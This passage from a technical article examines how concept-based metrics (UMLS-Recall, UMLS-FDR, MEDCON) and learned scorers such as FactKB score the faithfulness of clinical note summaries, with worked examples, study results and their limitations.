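The label is easiest to defend in *JMLR*, which uses exam questions, because there is no patient's note to be faithful to and the reference answer is the closest thing to an established fact. The researchers also compared UMLS-F1 with doctors' preferences between two systems' explanations and found a kappa of 0.69 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). That is substantial agreement, but the doctors reviewed only 20 questions and could see the reference answer when they chose.

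Treating unmatched concepts as false would mislead even for discharge summaries, which do have a source. In *DischargeSim*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2025) scored summaries from 18 language models with UMLS-F1, which they treat as a measure of concept coverage, and had DeepSeek-V3 rate factuality separately, out of 5. LLaMA3.1-70B had the highest UMLS-F1, at 0.43, and a factuality rating of 4.62. GPT-5-mini had a UMLS-F1 of only 0.37 but the highest factuality rating, 4.97. DeepSeek-V3's ratings may be wrong, since the researchers compared its preferences with those of clinicians on five other criteria but not on factuality. Even so, an F1 of 0.37 doesn't mean that 63% of the summary is false.

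Readers also need to check what is in a score's denominator, because its name may not show whether it is reference-based or source-based. *Divide-Prompt-Refine* (2026), which generates abstracts for biomedical papers, reports a "UMLS Recall" whose denominator is the number of concepts in the original abstract, so it is reference-based despite having the name of a source-based score. Conversely, Liu and colleagues calculated MEDCON-style precision, recall and F1 with the original note as the reference, so their recall is the same kind of score as UMLS-Recall and their precision is one minus UMLS-FDR.

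Reference-based scores also penalize a system for omitting information it was never given, such as details in the clinician's note that never came up in the conversation. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) checks whether the visit transcript supports each claim in the clinician's note, then reports recall separately for supported and unsupported claims. The same split would work for concept recall.

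Length affects reference-based precision in a similar way. The clinicians' notes in that study averaged 19.1 claims and the generated notes 36.9. Even if a generated note of average length contained everything in a clinician's note of average length, only about 52% of its claims would have a match. The researchers prioritized recall, partly because omissions seem more common than hallucinations in this kind of software.

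### Choices that change the result

Anyone using these formulas has several decisions to make, starting with what counts as the source. Gao and colleagues gave GPT-4 and BioMistral, an open medical model, all of a patient's earlier nursing notes along with the one to be summarised. On a sample of 100 notes, UMLS-FDR rose from 44.9% to 50.2% for GPT-4 and from 50.3% to 58.6% for BioMistral. The researchers concluded that the extra notes hindered summarisation, and recall did fall. But some of the concepts counted as false may have come from the earlier notes, making them true of the patient but absent from the text used for scoring. N should cover everything the summariser was given to read.

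Recall and FDR both depend on whether the user counts distinct concepts or every mention. Yim and colleagues compare sets, so each concept counts once. Suppose that a hospital record mentions heart failure twelve times and a penicillin allergy once, and the summary mentions only heart failure. Recall is 1/2 by distinct concepts and 12/13 by mentions. Counting mentions gives most weight to whatever clinicians have copied from one note to the next, so distinct concepts are usually the better choice for recall. If Summary A used the word "anticoagulated" twice, its FDR would be 25% by distinct concepts and 40% (2/5) by mentions.

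There are two main ways to average scores over many notes. A macro-average is the mean of the scores for each note, so all notes have equal weight. A micro-average adds up the counts first, so notes with many concepts have more weight. Summaries A and B have 13 concepts in total, one of which is not in the note. Their macro-averaged FDR is 12.5%, and their micro-averaged FDR is 7.7%. For recall, if one summary keeps all five concepts from a short note and another keeps 20 of the 100 concepts from a long note, the macro-average is 60% and the micro-average is 25/105, or 24%. *MedicalBench* (2026), a test of concept extraction, uses a micro-average for concepts and a macro-average for their supporting sentences, and labels each one.

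The average of many F1 scores is not the same as the F1 of the average precision and recall. If one summary has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, and another has the reverse, each has an F1 of 0.33, so the average F1 is also 0.33. But the average precision and average recall are both 0.6, which gives an F1 of 0.6. Liu and colleagues calculated F1 from average precision and recall in the fact-checking part of their study.

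All these averages can hide a failure on a rare but serious concept. If a system always omits pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung, and only 1% of notes mention it, average recall barely changes. *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary* (2019), a study of radiology reports, avoids a similar problem by calculating an F1 for each clinical finding over the whole test set and then averaging the scores, so rare diseases count as much as common ones. The same could be done for concepts that clinicians consider critical.

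A summary such as "Doing well, no changes" may contain no concepts, which leaves S empty. Recall is then 0, and FDR is 0/0, which is undefined. Suppose that 10 of a system's 100 summaries are like this and the other 90 have an average FDR of 20%. The overall average is 20% if the user skips the empty summaries, 18% if the program records their FDR as 0 and 28% if it records it as 100%. Replacing 0/0 with 0 therefore improves a system's average FDR when it produces summaries with no concepts. Skipping them is reasonable for FDR, as long as the user reports how many there were and still counts them in the average recall. *MedicalBench* similarly gives a recall of 0 to a system that returns no evidence sentences.

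A score of zero may also come from the scoring program. Yim and colleagues scored the physical-examination section of each note separately. BART, a summarisation model that predates current LLMs, had a MEDCON of 0.00 on this section when it wrote the whole note in a single pass and 34.8 when it wrote the note section by section. In a single pass, the model often reached its length limit before it got to the section. But the program also located sections by their headings, so it missed examination findings that had no heading above them.

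Finally, the extractor settings have to be the same for every system. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* used the 2022 release throughout because concept counts change between releases. In many papers, this consistency is impossible to check. *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models for Medical Question Answering?* (2026) found that the publications it surveyed often under-reported both the release and the filtering.

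### The scores in use: nursing notes and QGSumm

In 2024, Gao and colleagues evaluated their own system, QGSumm, using UMLS-Recall, UMLS-FDR and FactKB, a trained classifier that scores a summary's consistency with its source from 0 to 1. The models in the study are now old, but its results show how these scores behave on thousands of real notes.

QGSumm starts from BART and learns without human-written summaries. During training, a separate classifier uses the note and the summary in turn to predict whether the patient will be readmitted within 30 days of discharge and which of 25 groups of conditions the patient has. Training rewards summaries that lead to predictions close to those from the note, and penalizes length. A second version, labelled "similarity" below, is trained instead to make the summary resemble the note.

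The researchers compared QGSumm with two general summarisers, BART and Pegasus, and with GPT-4 and BioMistral, which each received one example summary in the prompt. They also ran two methods that only copy text from the note. Lead-40% takes the first 40% of the note, and TextRank picks the sentences it ranks as most central. The test set was 3,079 nursing notes from MIMIC-III, each 50 to 800 tokens long, a number limited by the cost of running GPT-4.

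| Method | UMLS-Recall (%) | UMLS-FDR (%) | FactKB | Length (% of note) | Readmission, weighted F1 | Readmission, F1 for readmitted patients | Conditions, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original notes | – | – | – | – | 85.2 | 19.7 | 28.7 |
| BART | 36.4 | 8.7 | 0.78 | 31.9 | 78.8 | 11.1 | 20.5 |
| GPT-4 | 59.2 | 44.2 | 0.77 | 53.6 | 85.6 | 21.5 | 23.6 |
| BioMistral | 55.4 | 50.0 | 0.68 | 69.2 | 80.1 | 10.7 | 21.4 |
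| Pegasus | 32.2 | 47.4 | 0.65 | 51.9 | 77.1 | 9.3 | 17.5 |
| QGSumm, similarity | 53.1 | 20.7 | 0.82 | 51.7 | 79.5 | 12.0 | 22.4 |
| QGSumm, both predictions | 58.8 | 24.1 | 0.80 | 48.2 | 84.2 | 17.2 | 25.1 |
| Lead-40% | 42.7 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 40.0 | 83.1 | 12.6 | 21.7 |
| TextRank | 58.5 | 0.08 | 0.95 | 51.9 | 81.9 | 14.4 | 23.3 |

The last three columns show how well a classifier could predict readmission and the patient's conditions from the summaries alone, on a scale of 0 to 100.

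At face value, GPT-4 and QGSumm keep almost the same share of the note's concepts, but GPT-4 adds far more that are not in the note. Gao and colleagues conclude that QGSumm hallucinates less. They suggest that GPT-4 may introduce inconsistent information because it tends to rephrase and expand the notes, although the prompt instructed it to include only information from the note.

Some of the 44.2% is probably correct rewording. In the researchers' artificial example note, the nurse writes "hr", "rr", "sats" and "nc", and GPT-4 correctly expands them to heart rate, respiratory rate, oxygen saturation and nasal cannula (a tube that delivers oxygen through the nose). But any abbreviation that QuickUMLS fails to recognise in the note becomes a false discovery when the summary spells it out, as with "SOB" in Summary D. BioMistral's summary of the same note makes a real error by turning a soft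 abdomen, a normal finding, into an "abdominal soft mass". UMLS-FDR would not distinguish this error from a correctly expanded abbreviation that QuickUMLS missed in the note.

The number of concepts is further evidence of this. Dividing recall by one minus FDR gives the ratio of distinct concepts in the summaries to those in the notes, though only as an estimate, because the inputs are averages over many notes. For GPT-4 the ratio is 0.592/0.558, or 1.06, so its summaries had slightly more distinct concepts than the notes, at about half the length. The ratio is about 0.77 for QGSumm and 0.40 for BART. Much of GPT-4's excess may be because the extractor recognised more terms in its plain prose than in the nurses' shorthand, which seems likelier than GPT-4 filling its summaries with invented material.

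Another experiment suggests that FDR depends on style. The researchers trained BART on just ten notes paired with GPT-4's summaries. BART's summaries doubled in length, from 31.9% of the note to 65.0%, and its recall rose from 36.4% to 52.5%. Its FDR rose from 8.7% to 44.5%, almost exactly GPT-4's figure, while its FactKB score barely changed, from 0.78 to 0.76. BART could have learned to invent things, to reword the note, or both, and we can't tell which from the scores.

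TextRank only copies sentences from the note, yet it compares well with the systems that write their own. It matched QGSumm's recall at a similar length, with an FDR of almost zero and a higher FactKB score. QGSumm did better only on the predictions.

One clinician also rated four of the systems' summaries of 25 notes, 100 in all, without knowing which system had written which. The clinician scored each summary from 1 to 5 on informativeness, fluency, consistency with the note, and relevance, which included conciseness. To compare QGSumm with another system, the researchers counted the notes on which QGSumm scored higher and those on which it scored lower, then tested whether the split could be due to chance.

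QGSumm was rated significantly better than BART on all four criteria, including consistency. But BART had a much lower UMLS-FDR, 8.7% against QGSumm's 24.1%, and their FactKB scores were almost equal. QGSumm was also rated higher on relevance, although its summaries were 50% longer. In the artificial example, BART covered only the first half of the note. The clinician may have marked it down for this on consistency as well, but the ratings don't include reasons for the scores.

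The comparisons of QGSumm with GPT-4 and BioMistral were mostly inconclusive. The two LLMs scored about the same as QGSumm on informativeness and slightly higher on fluency, while QGSumm scored higher on consistency and relevance. Only QGSumm's lead over BioMistral on consistency was statistically significant. That result agrees with UMLS-FDR, which was 50.0% for BioMistral.

With 25 notes and no ties, one system has to score higher than the other on at least 18 for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the clinician scored the two equally on 15 notes, one has to score higher on at least nine of the remaining ten. A test this small can reliably detect only a large difference, so the clinician's ratings don't show whether QGSumm was more faithful than GPT-4, even though their UMLS-FDR differed by 20 points.

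## Clinical errors that concept matching misses and correct statements it penalises

Summary B's five wrong statements don't affect its concept scores, because a set of CUIs records only which concepts a text mentions. "Denies chest pain" and "chest pain" add the same CUI to the set. Summary A is accurate but scores worst of the four, because it mentions fewer of the note's concepts and uses the term "anticoagulated", which isn't in the note.

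Yim and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that MEDCON does not weight concepts or label their assertion status, meaning whether the text describes a condition as present, absent or uncertain.

### What a list of concepts leaves out

The table gives invented examples. If an extractor returns only the plain medical terms, both texts in each row have the same concepts.

| Information lost | Source note | Summary |
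|---|---|---|
| Negation | Denies chest pain | Chest pain |
| Uncertainty | Possible pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| Dose | Warfarin 2 mg daily | Warfarin 20 mg daily |
| Laboratory value | INR 2.6 | INR 6.2 |
| Time and current status | Foley removed | Foley in place |
| Side of the body | Left hip fracture | Right hip fracture |
| Whose condition it is | Mother had breast cancer | Patient had breast cancer |
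| Which drug treats which problem | Metoprolol for atrial fibrillation, lisinopril for high blood pressure | Lisinopril for atrial fibrillation, metoprolol for high blood pressure |
| Planned or done | Will order chest CT | Chest CT done |

An extractor will occasionally register one of these changes, if UMLS happens to list the combined term, such as a drug with its strength.

Several of these errors have appeared in real texts. In one hospital course that Adams and colleagues examined, the model wrongly linked azithromycin, an antibiotic, to the prevention of a particular infection. In another, it copied advice to rest from an earlier note, although the patient was gravely ill by the time of discharge. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues, 2026) reports a clinician-approved reference note in ACI-BENCH that describes a tender left wrist in a patient who had come about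 pain in the right arm. In *ClinicalBench*, a set of questions about hospital records, Stinard (2026) found eight questions whose official answers attributed a relative's disease to the patient.

Whether a test has been recommended or already ordered can determine whether anyone acts. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), which describes a rating form for clinicians, gives the example of a DEXA scan, a test of bone density. If a consultant recommends that the family doctor arrange the scan, a summary has to include it. If the consultant has already ordered it, knowing this is useful to the family doctor but not essential. Both versions contain the concept "DEXA scan", so concept matching can miss the difference.

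The table is not exhaustive. *CliniCIRCA* (2026), a system that builds timelines from mental health records, requires a rewritten event to preserve most of the items above, as well as severity, frequency and any condition attached to the event, such as "if symptoms return".

Such errors were common in the study by Adams and colleagues, where clinicians marked 11% of summary items as having incorrect details (about 2.9 per summary) and 4% as not in the notes (about 1.0 per summary). They judged 57% of the incorrect details to be critical. Even with a perfect extractor, UMLS-FDR would rarely detect items with incorrect details, because the items themselves appear in the source. The study covered only 29 summaries, and the model that wrote them predates current LLMs, so the proportions may be different now.

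Stinard derives a limit on how often a system can be right if it assumes that the patient has every condition mentioned. If a fifth of the mentions of diabetes in a set of records describe it as, for example, absent, possible or affecting a relative, such a system can be right about at most 80% of the mentions. According to Stinard, the limit is well below 100% for conditions such as pneumonia and diabetes.

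Gupta and colleagues, who work for a company that makes note-writing software, tested a stand-in for MEDCON that uses a list of medical words, plus phrases for doses and laboratory results, instead of UMLS. They planted one defect at a time in up to 40 reference notes from ACI-BENCH and compared each altered note with its original. To three decimal places, the score didn't change when they inserted a normal examination finding that was not in the note, relabelled an active problem as "History of", or swapped the patient's sex. Deleting a dose or a side of the body lowered the score by 0.037, the largest effect of the 11 defects. Deleting 15% of the words at random lowered it by 0.125.

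A single error in a note of several hundred words can't change an F1 score much, so small drops are expected. Drops of zero are more worrying, because the score would not fall however many notes contained the error. MEDCON itself could detect some invented examination findings that the stand-in's word list lacks, but its score would probably fall less when a dose is missing, because the stand-in counts doses explicitly.

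### Correct statements that count as false

Concept scores also penalise accurate summaries that use different terms from the note, as they do with "anticoagulated" in Summary A. Some mismatches come from the vocabulary, such as SNOMED CT's separate entries for a rash as a finding and a rash as a change in the tissue. *SynGP500* (2025), a collection of synthetic general practice notes, treats the two as equivalent because clinicians do. If the note has one code and the summary has the other, a score that requires the same code would count the first as omitted and the second as invented.

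In other cases, the vocabulary has no code for what the note describes. *Hierarchical Retrieval with Out-Of-Vocabulary Queries* (2025) gives the example of "cold-induced tingling in fingers", which has no equivalent in SNOMED CT. The closest entry is the broader "paresthesia of finger" (paresthesia means tingling or numbness). If an extractor finds only "tingling" in the note, a summary that correctly uses the broader medical term would appear to have added information.

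Narrower terms are harder to judge. Suppose a note records pneumonia and a sputum sample that grew *Streptococcus pneumoniae*. A summary that says "pneumococcal pneumonia" has combined the two correctly. If the note never mentions the sample, the same phrase is a hallucination. UMLS-FDR counts one false discovery in each case.

Concept matching penalises correct summaries most when they interpret the note, because a sentence that combines several findings usually needs a word that appears in none of them. A summary that only lists terms copied from the note avoids this penalty.

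### Requiring more than a shared code

The obvious fix is to count a match only if the two texts also agree about the concept. The table shows the results for Summaries A and B as requirements are added one at a time, assuming the software makes no mistakes.

| Requirement for a match | A: recall | A: FDR | B: recall | B: FDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 33% | 25% | 100% | 0% |
| Also the same presence or absence | 33% | 25% | 67% | 33% |
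| Also the same current status | 33% | 25% | 56% | 44% |
| Also the same dose or value | 22% | 50% | 44% | 56% |
| As above, but accepting sound inferences as supported | 22% | 0% | 44% | 56% |

Checking whether each finding is present or absent catches B's errors about chest pain, breathlessness and fever. Checking current status catches the catheter error, and checking the dose catches the warfarin error. With all three checks, B's FDR is 5/9, which is its true share of wrong statements. But comparing values worsens A's score, because "in the therapeutic range" is not the same string as "2.6". A's FDR is correct only when the program also accepts that an INR of 2.6 is in the range and that a patient on warfarin is anticoagulated. A's recall stays at 22%, which is fair because A omits the drug, the dose and the exact INR. Summaries C and D have the same scores in every row.

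#### Labels for negation and other assertions

NegEx, a set of rules published in 2001, looks for trigger phrases such as "denies" or "no evidence of" and marks medical terms within a few words of them as negated. ConText, a later extension, also looks for signs that a condition is in the past, hypothetical or a relative's. Stinard's system uses 122 such patterns to assign one of seven labels: present, absent, possible, conditional, hypothetical, family history or historical. *Beyond Negation Detection* (2025) notes that most earlier tools focus on negation, and adds classifiers that learn the other labels from examples.

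Rules are easy to run and inspect, but they miss some common clinical wording. "Removed" is not a negation, so a rule that only detects negation would still label a removed Foley catheter as present. *Clinical Text Summarization with Syntax-Based Negation and Semantic Concept Identification* reports that trigger lists also fail when the negation is part of the concept's name. "Afebrile" (without fever) is an example. If the note uses "no fever" and the summary uses "afebrile", the two may get different codes as well as different labels.

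Labelling errors also accumulate, because the program has to label both the note and the summary. If it labels 95% of concepts correctly and its mistakes in the two texts are unrelated, both labels will be correct for only about 90% of the concepts that a summary reports accurately (0.95 × 0.95). Most of the other 10% would count as both omissions and hallucinations. A summary that copies the note would avoid this problem, because the program would make the same mistakes in both texts.

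In long records, concept matching can also miss errors about timing. If a patient had a fever on Monday and none on Thursday, the source contains both "fever, present" and "fever, absent", so a summary that wrongly reports a fever on Thursday can still match the source. The longer the stay, the more concepts will have both labels, so the labels need dates. *RadEval* (2025), a collection of metrics for radiology reports, includes Temporal Entity F1, which scores information about time.

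#### Concepts with attributes and relations

A program can store more detail as triples of concept, attribute and value, such as (warfarin, dose, 2 mg) or (Foley, status, removed). It can store relations the same way, as in (metoprolol, treats, atrial fibrillation). *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), a question-answering test built on discharge summaries, uses a scheme in which each diagnosis has fields for status, site, side, assertion and time, and drugs are linked to the diagnoses they treat. In principle, such a scheme covers every row in the table of lost information.

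Most published tests of scores that include relations come from radiology. RadGraph F1 compares the findings and body parts in two reports and the relations between them. *CTest-Metric* (2026) planted errors in CT reports and found that RadGraph F1 fell by 0.09 at the lowest error level, 0.16 at the next and 0.40 with many errors. BERTScore, which compares words by their representations in a language model, fell by only about 0.02 even with many errors. But RadGraph's relations suit scans and don't cover doses or the reasons for prescribing a drug.

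Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*, checked summaries of hospital records for negation, numbers, timing and implication using fixed rules rather than an LLM. They report a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.82 on 3,786 short statements from 104 summaries. Their method checks statements rather than scoring concepts, but the results suggest that simple rules can compare much of the information that CUIs leave out.

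The main drawback of comparing attributes such as dose is that the program has more to extract and can make more errors. It has to recognise equivalent values, because "1 mg twice daily" is the same daily dose as "2 mg daily". The user must also decide how to score a summary that gives no value. "On warfarin" is true of the patient in the example, so it should not count as a false discovery, but it omits the dose. The simplest solution is to ignore missing attributes when calculating FDR and count them as misses when calculating recall.

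#### Credit for related concepts

None of these additions helps with paraphrase, which requires information about how concepts are related. One option is to follow the "is a" links from a concept to broader ones in the UMLS hierarchy and give credit for a broader term.

In *DOSSIER*, Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues (2024) used links of this kind to check claims about patients against tables of their drugs, laboratory results and vital signs. Their example is a claim that a patient took blood thinners when the table lists only warfarin. They took 7.3 million links from a database compiled from medical abstracts, keeping only those with at least 15 references. On 4,250 claims generated from templates, accuracy was 55.0% without the links, 63.1% with them, and 75.1% when they also used software to identify the UMLS concepts in each claim. Claims generated from templates are more regular than clinicians'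 prose, so accuracy on real summaries could well be lower.

A summary should get credit for a term more general than the one in the note, but not for a more specific one. "Warfarin" in the note supports "anticoagulant" in the summary, but "anticoagulant" does not support "warfarin", because the patient might be taking another drug. Negation reverses this, so "no infection" supports "no pneumonia" but not the reverse. A score that gives credit in both directions, or ignores negation when it follows the links, will accept invented details. Links also can't establish that treatment is working. The patient in the example counts as anticoagulated because her INR is 2.6, but a patient whose INR was 1.1 after one tablet of warfarin would not.

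The alternative is to compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to terms so that similar terms have similar numbers. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RaTEScore*, do this for radiology reports. Their program labels each term as anatomy, an abnormality, a disease, or an abnormality or disease that the report rules out. It pairs each term in one report with the most similar term in the other and calculates

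S = Σ (W × similarity) / Σ W,

where W is a weight that depends on the types of the two terms. If the types differ, the program multiplies the similarity by a penalty. It repeats the calculation in the other direction and combines the results as in F1. For "chest pain" in Summary B, which the note rules out, a penalty of 0.5 would halve the credit. (The figure is only for illustration, as the researchers fitted the penalty and the weights to radiologists' ratings.)

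One test of the score used an LLM to rewrite each of 847 reports twice, once with synonyms and once with the opposite meaning. A good metric should give the synonym version a higher score.

| Metric | Synonym version scored higher |
|---|---|
| RaTEScore | 67.0% |
| CheXbert | 66.6% |
| RadGraph F1 | 46.3% |
| BERTScore | 14.0% |

BERTScore usually gave a higher score to the report with the opposite meaning, probably because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, while rephrasing it changes several. RaTEScore did much better but still failed on a third of the reports. CheXbert did almost as well as RaTEScore, although it recognises only 14 findings on chest X-rays. RadGraph's result is partly due to its training on chest X-rays, since these reports came from nine types of imaging.

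Matching by embeddings, unlike matching by exact codes, can give an invented finding partial credit for resembling a real one. RaTEScore, for example, pairs every term with its nearest neighbour, however distant. Adams and colleagues judged exact CUI matching too strict for hospital notes, so they trained a small classifier to separate true synonyms from terms that are merely related. The classifier uses embeddings, spelling and UMLS categories, but training it requires hand-labelled pairs of terms.

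#### Weights for clinical importance

UMLS-Recall gives every concept the same weight. A summary that omits only warfarin from the example note has a recall of 8/9 (89%), and so does one that omits only Tylenol. If warfarin had a weight of 5 and the other eight concepts a weight of 1, the first summary would have a recall of 8/13 (62%) and the second 12/13 (92%).

Equal weighting is a problem for other metrics too. *ReEvalMed* (2025) compared medical reports with clinically insignificant errors to reports with a single significant one. Every metric it tested scored the reports with the significant error higher, seemingly because the insignificant errors often changed more of the text.

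The weights are hard to choose. RaTEScore learns them from radiologists, and Zhao and colleagues explain that normal findings matter less because a body part is assumed to be normal unless the radiology report states otherwise. That assumption would be unsafe in the example note, where the absence of chest pain and breathlessness is some of the most useful information.

Other researchers estimate importance fact by fact. According to Lin and colleagues, MED-OMIT weights each omitted fact by how much it changes a simulated list of possible diagnoses. This could undervalue the Foley catheter, which needs care whatever the diagnosis. CARE has LLM judges rate the importance of each source sentence. Lin and colleagues' own system, OmitEHR, learns what matters from hospital courses that clinicians wrote, so it doesn't need the judges but may learn to omit what clinicians habitually omit.

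*ASCRIBE* (2026), a system that writes visit notes in Thai, reports recall without numerical weights, once for all the facts in the reference note and once for only those that affect diagnosis or treatment or must be in the note. This is easier to explain than a weighted average, and the same split would work for UMLS-Recall if a clinician sorted the concepts first.

Weighting concepts doesn't fix a score that ignores attributes such as dose. Summary B mentions warfarin, so a heavier weight on the drug gives B more credit even though the dose is ten times too high. If the dose also has to match, a weight of 5 on warfarin raises B's FDR from 56% to 69% (9/13).

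## FactKB and other learned consistency scorers

Each repair in the previous section restores one kind of information that is lost when text is reduced to a list of concepts. A learned consistency scorer instead uses a trained model to compare the full sentences of a source and a summary and return a score for how well they agree. It has no hand-written rules for negation or doses, so it can detect a wrong dose only if it learned to from its training examples.

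FactKB, one of the scores that Gao and colleagues applied to nursing notes, is convenient to examine because it is small, its code is public, and its developers tested it on several kinds of text.

### How FactKB works

*FactKB* (Feng, Balachandran and colleagues, 2023) starts from RoBERTa-base, a language model with about 125 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). RoBERTa was trained to predict hidden words in a passage from the words that remained. The researchers trained it further in the same way on text made from facts, then trained it to judge summaries. They added the training on facts because the scorers of the time often missed errors about who did what. In one collection of BBC news summaries, more than half of the errors concerned people, things, events or the relations between them.

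The facts came from YAGO, an encyclopaedic knowledge base that stores each fact as two entities and the relation between them, such as Johannes Kepler, "is the author of" and *Astronomia nova*. The researchers turned these facts into text in three ways and trained a separate version of the model on each.

| Strategy | Construction of the text | Example from the paper, with a blank for the hidden word | Size |
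|---|---|---|---|
| Entity wiki | The facts that YAGO links directly to one entity | Johannes Kepler is an ____. Johannes Kepler is the author of Astronomia nova. | 5.4 million tokens |
| Evidence extraction | One incomplete fact, then the opening paragraph of the entity's Wikipedia article | "Hillary Clinton party affiliation ____", then a paragraph that calls her a member of the Democratic Party | 12.2 million tokens |
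| Knowledge walk | A chain of up to five linked facts | University of Edinburgh located in Scotland located in ____ is a continent | 2.7 million tokens |

Evidence extraction is the closest of these strategies to checking a summary, because the answer is in the accompanying paragraph. The other two mostly train the model to recall and combine facts, some of which may be wrong. The full Kepler example also gives his birthplace as Italy, but he was born in what is now Germany.

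Feng and colleagues then trained each version on FactCollect, a collection of 9,567 pairs of news articles and summaries from CNN, the *Daily Mail* and the BBC. People had labelled each summary factual or non-factual, and the two labels are about equally common. The model's input is the summary, a separator and the article, in that order. It produces one number for "factual", f, and one for "non-factual", n, and the score is

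score = e^f / (e^f + e^n).

If f and n are equal, the score is 0.5. If f is larger by 1.27, the score is 0.78. The score estimates the probability that a person would label the whole summary factual, so 0.78 does not mean that 78% of the summary's statements are supported. The model learned to make this estimate from news.

One summary in the FactKB paper says that an elephant was hit by a stone at a zoo, but in the article the elephant threw the stone, which killed a girl. FactKB gave this summary 0.0043, while FactCC, an older scorer trained on artificial errors, gave it 1.0000. The researchers picked such examples to show FactKB at its best, but concept matching would miss this error because only the relation between the elephant and the stone is wrong.

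### Results on news and on scientific claims

Feng and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on factual and non-factual examples. Guessing gives about 50%, however common each label is. The FactKB column gives the range across the three versions.

| Test set | Type of text | FactKB (%) | RoBERTa without the added facts (%) | SummaC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCollect, all | News | 89.1–89.4 | 76.1 | 86.6 |
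| FactCollect, CNN and *Daily Mail* only | News | 77.3–78.3 | 62.5 | 75.4 |
| FactCollect, BBC only | News | 76.4–77.3 | 62.1 | 71.9 |
| CovidFact | Claims from a COVID-19 forum | 63.7–64.8 | 59.0 | 57.6 |
| HealthVer | Claims about COVID-19 research | 58.5–60.1 | 55.0 | 52.5 |
| SciFact | Claims from biomedical papers | 61.4–63.1 | 58.1 | 59.8 |

FactKB scores 89% on the whole news set but about 77% on each part of it, probably because most of the CNN and *Daily Mail* summaries are factual and most of the BBC ones are not. Suppose 90% of the CNN and *Daily Mail* summaries and 10% of the BBC summaries were factual, with equal numbers from each part. A program that looked only at the outlet, and labelled every CNN or *Daily Mail* summary factual and every BBC summary non-factual, would have a balanced accuracy of 90% on the whole set but 50% on either part. For someone scoring a single kind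 of clinical note, 77% is therefore a better measure than 89% of how FactKB performs on familiar text.

The last three test sets contain scientific claims to check against research papers. FactKB was not trained on such material, and its lead over plain RoBERTa shrinks to between 3 and 6 points. HealthVer and SciFact originally had a third label, "not enough information", for claims that the evidence neither supports nor refutes. The researchers removed those claims because FactKB has only two outputs. Many invented statements in clinical summaries are of this type. For example, if a summary lists return precautions that nobody gave, the note doesn't mention them, so it neither supports nor contradicts them. The results on HealthVer and SciFact therefore don't show whether FactKB would detect such statements.

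A scorer with 60% accuracy is of little use when errors are rare. Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences, or about 15 in 1,000. A scorer that classified 60% of hallucinated sentences and 60% of other sentences correctly would flag 9 of those 15, but also 394 of the other 985, so about one flag in 45 would be right. Hallucinations are more common per summary, and Williams and colleagues found them in 42 of every 100. The same scorer would flag 25 of those 42 and 23 of the other 58, so nearly half of its flags would still be wrong.

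Feng and colleagues built a version with medical knowledge by replacing YAGO with UMLS. With the knowledge-walk strategy, it reached 88.4% on FactCollect, compared with 89.1% for YAGO. But FactCollect is news, so the experiment shows only that using medical facts does little harm to the scorer's performance on news. They did not test the UMLS version on medical text.

### Other kinds of learned scorer

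Most learned scorers reduce the comparison to a task that language models can already do. One is natural language inference (NLI), which is deciding whether one text supports another (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). The example note entails "no shortness of breath", contradicts "Foley in place" and is neutral about "return precautions given". A hallucination can be contradicted or neutral, so a scorer has to count both.

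SummaC splits the source and the summary into sentences and has an NLI model score every pair. According to *Divide-Prompt-Refine*, one version learns to combine all the scores for each summary sentence instead of keeping only the highest, which makes it less sensitive to a single unusual score. Comparing single sentences works poorly for conversations. If a doctor asks, "Any chest pain?" and the patient answers, "No", neither sentence alone supports "denies chest pain".

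Question-answering scorers turn the summary into questions. QUALS generates questions and answers from the summary, filters out the poor ones, and uses a model to estimate how well the rest fit the source. QuestEval compares answers by the words they share. According to *FactPICO*, answers with no word in common get 0 and identical answers get 1. For Summary B, a question about the warfarin dose would produce "20 mg daily" from the summary and "2 mg daily" from the note. Two of the three words match, so the usual word-overlap F1 would be 0.67 despite the tenfold overdose. "SOB" and "shortness of breath" would get 0, although they mean the same thing.

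BARTScore uses likelihood. It is the average log-probability that BART assigns to the words of the summary when it has the source as input, so a summary that the source makes predictable scores closer to zero. One wrong number barely moves the average. If 40 words average −0.50 and a wrong dose lowers the value of one of them to −6, the score falls only to −0.64. (These figures are invented.)

The remaining scorers estimate alignment, the degree to which the source contains the information in the summary. CTC estimates alignment for each word of the summary and averages the scores. AlignScore is a RoBERTa model trained on 4.7 million examples from seven tasks, including NLI, fact checking and question answering. It divides the source into overlapping chunks of about 350 tokens, scores each summary sentence against every chunk, and averages the highest score for each sentence. MiniCheck was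 trained on examples generated by GPT-4, each of which requires checking several facts against several sentences. It labels each summary sentence as supported or unsupported.

Averaging over sentences hides serious errors in long summaries. A perfect sentence scorer would reject three of Summary B's four sentences, for an average of 0.25. If a 20-sentence hospital course contained the same overdose and no other error, the average would be 0.95. *FactPICO* (2024) instead uses the lowest score when it applies DAE, a scorer that checks the grammatical links between words. This keeps one serious error from being averaged away, but it also lets one mistake by the scorer determine the result.

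These scorers' performance outside news depends heavily on the text. In *From Detection to Diagnosis* (2026), the small version of MiniCheck scored about 50 out of 100 on DROP, a reading-comprehension test. It scored about 72 on questions about medical abstracts and above 75 on CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19 research. Biomedical vocabulary alone therefore doesn't make it fail, although these texts are published research written in full sentences.

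*FactPICO* reports weaker results on the same kind of material. It compares scores for plain-language summaries of medical studies with experts' average ratings, using Kendall's tau-b, which depends on how often two measures put a pair of summaries in the same order. The correlation was 0.29 for both QuestEval and QAFactEval (another question-answering scorer), 0.24 for AlignScore and 0.15 for DAE. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.24 means that AlignScore and the experts order 62% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% expected by chance. GPT-4, prompted to rate the summaries, reached 0.48.

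### What changes when the source is a patient's note

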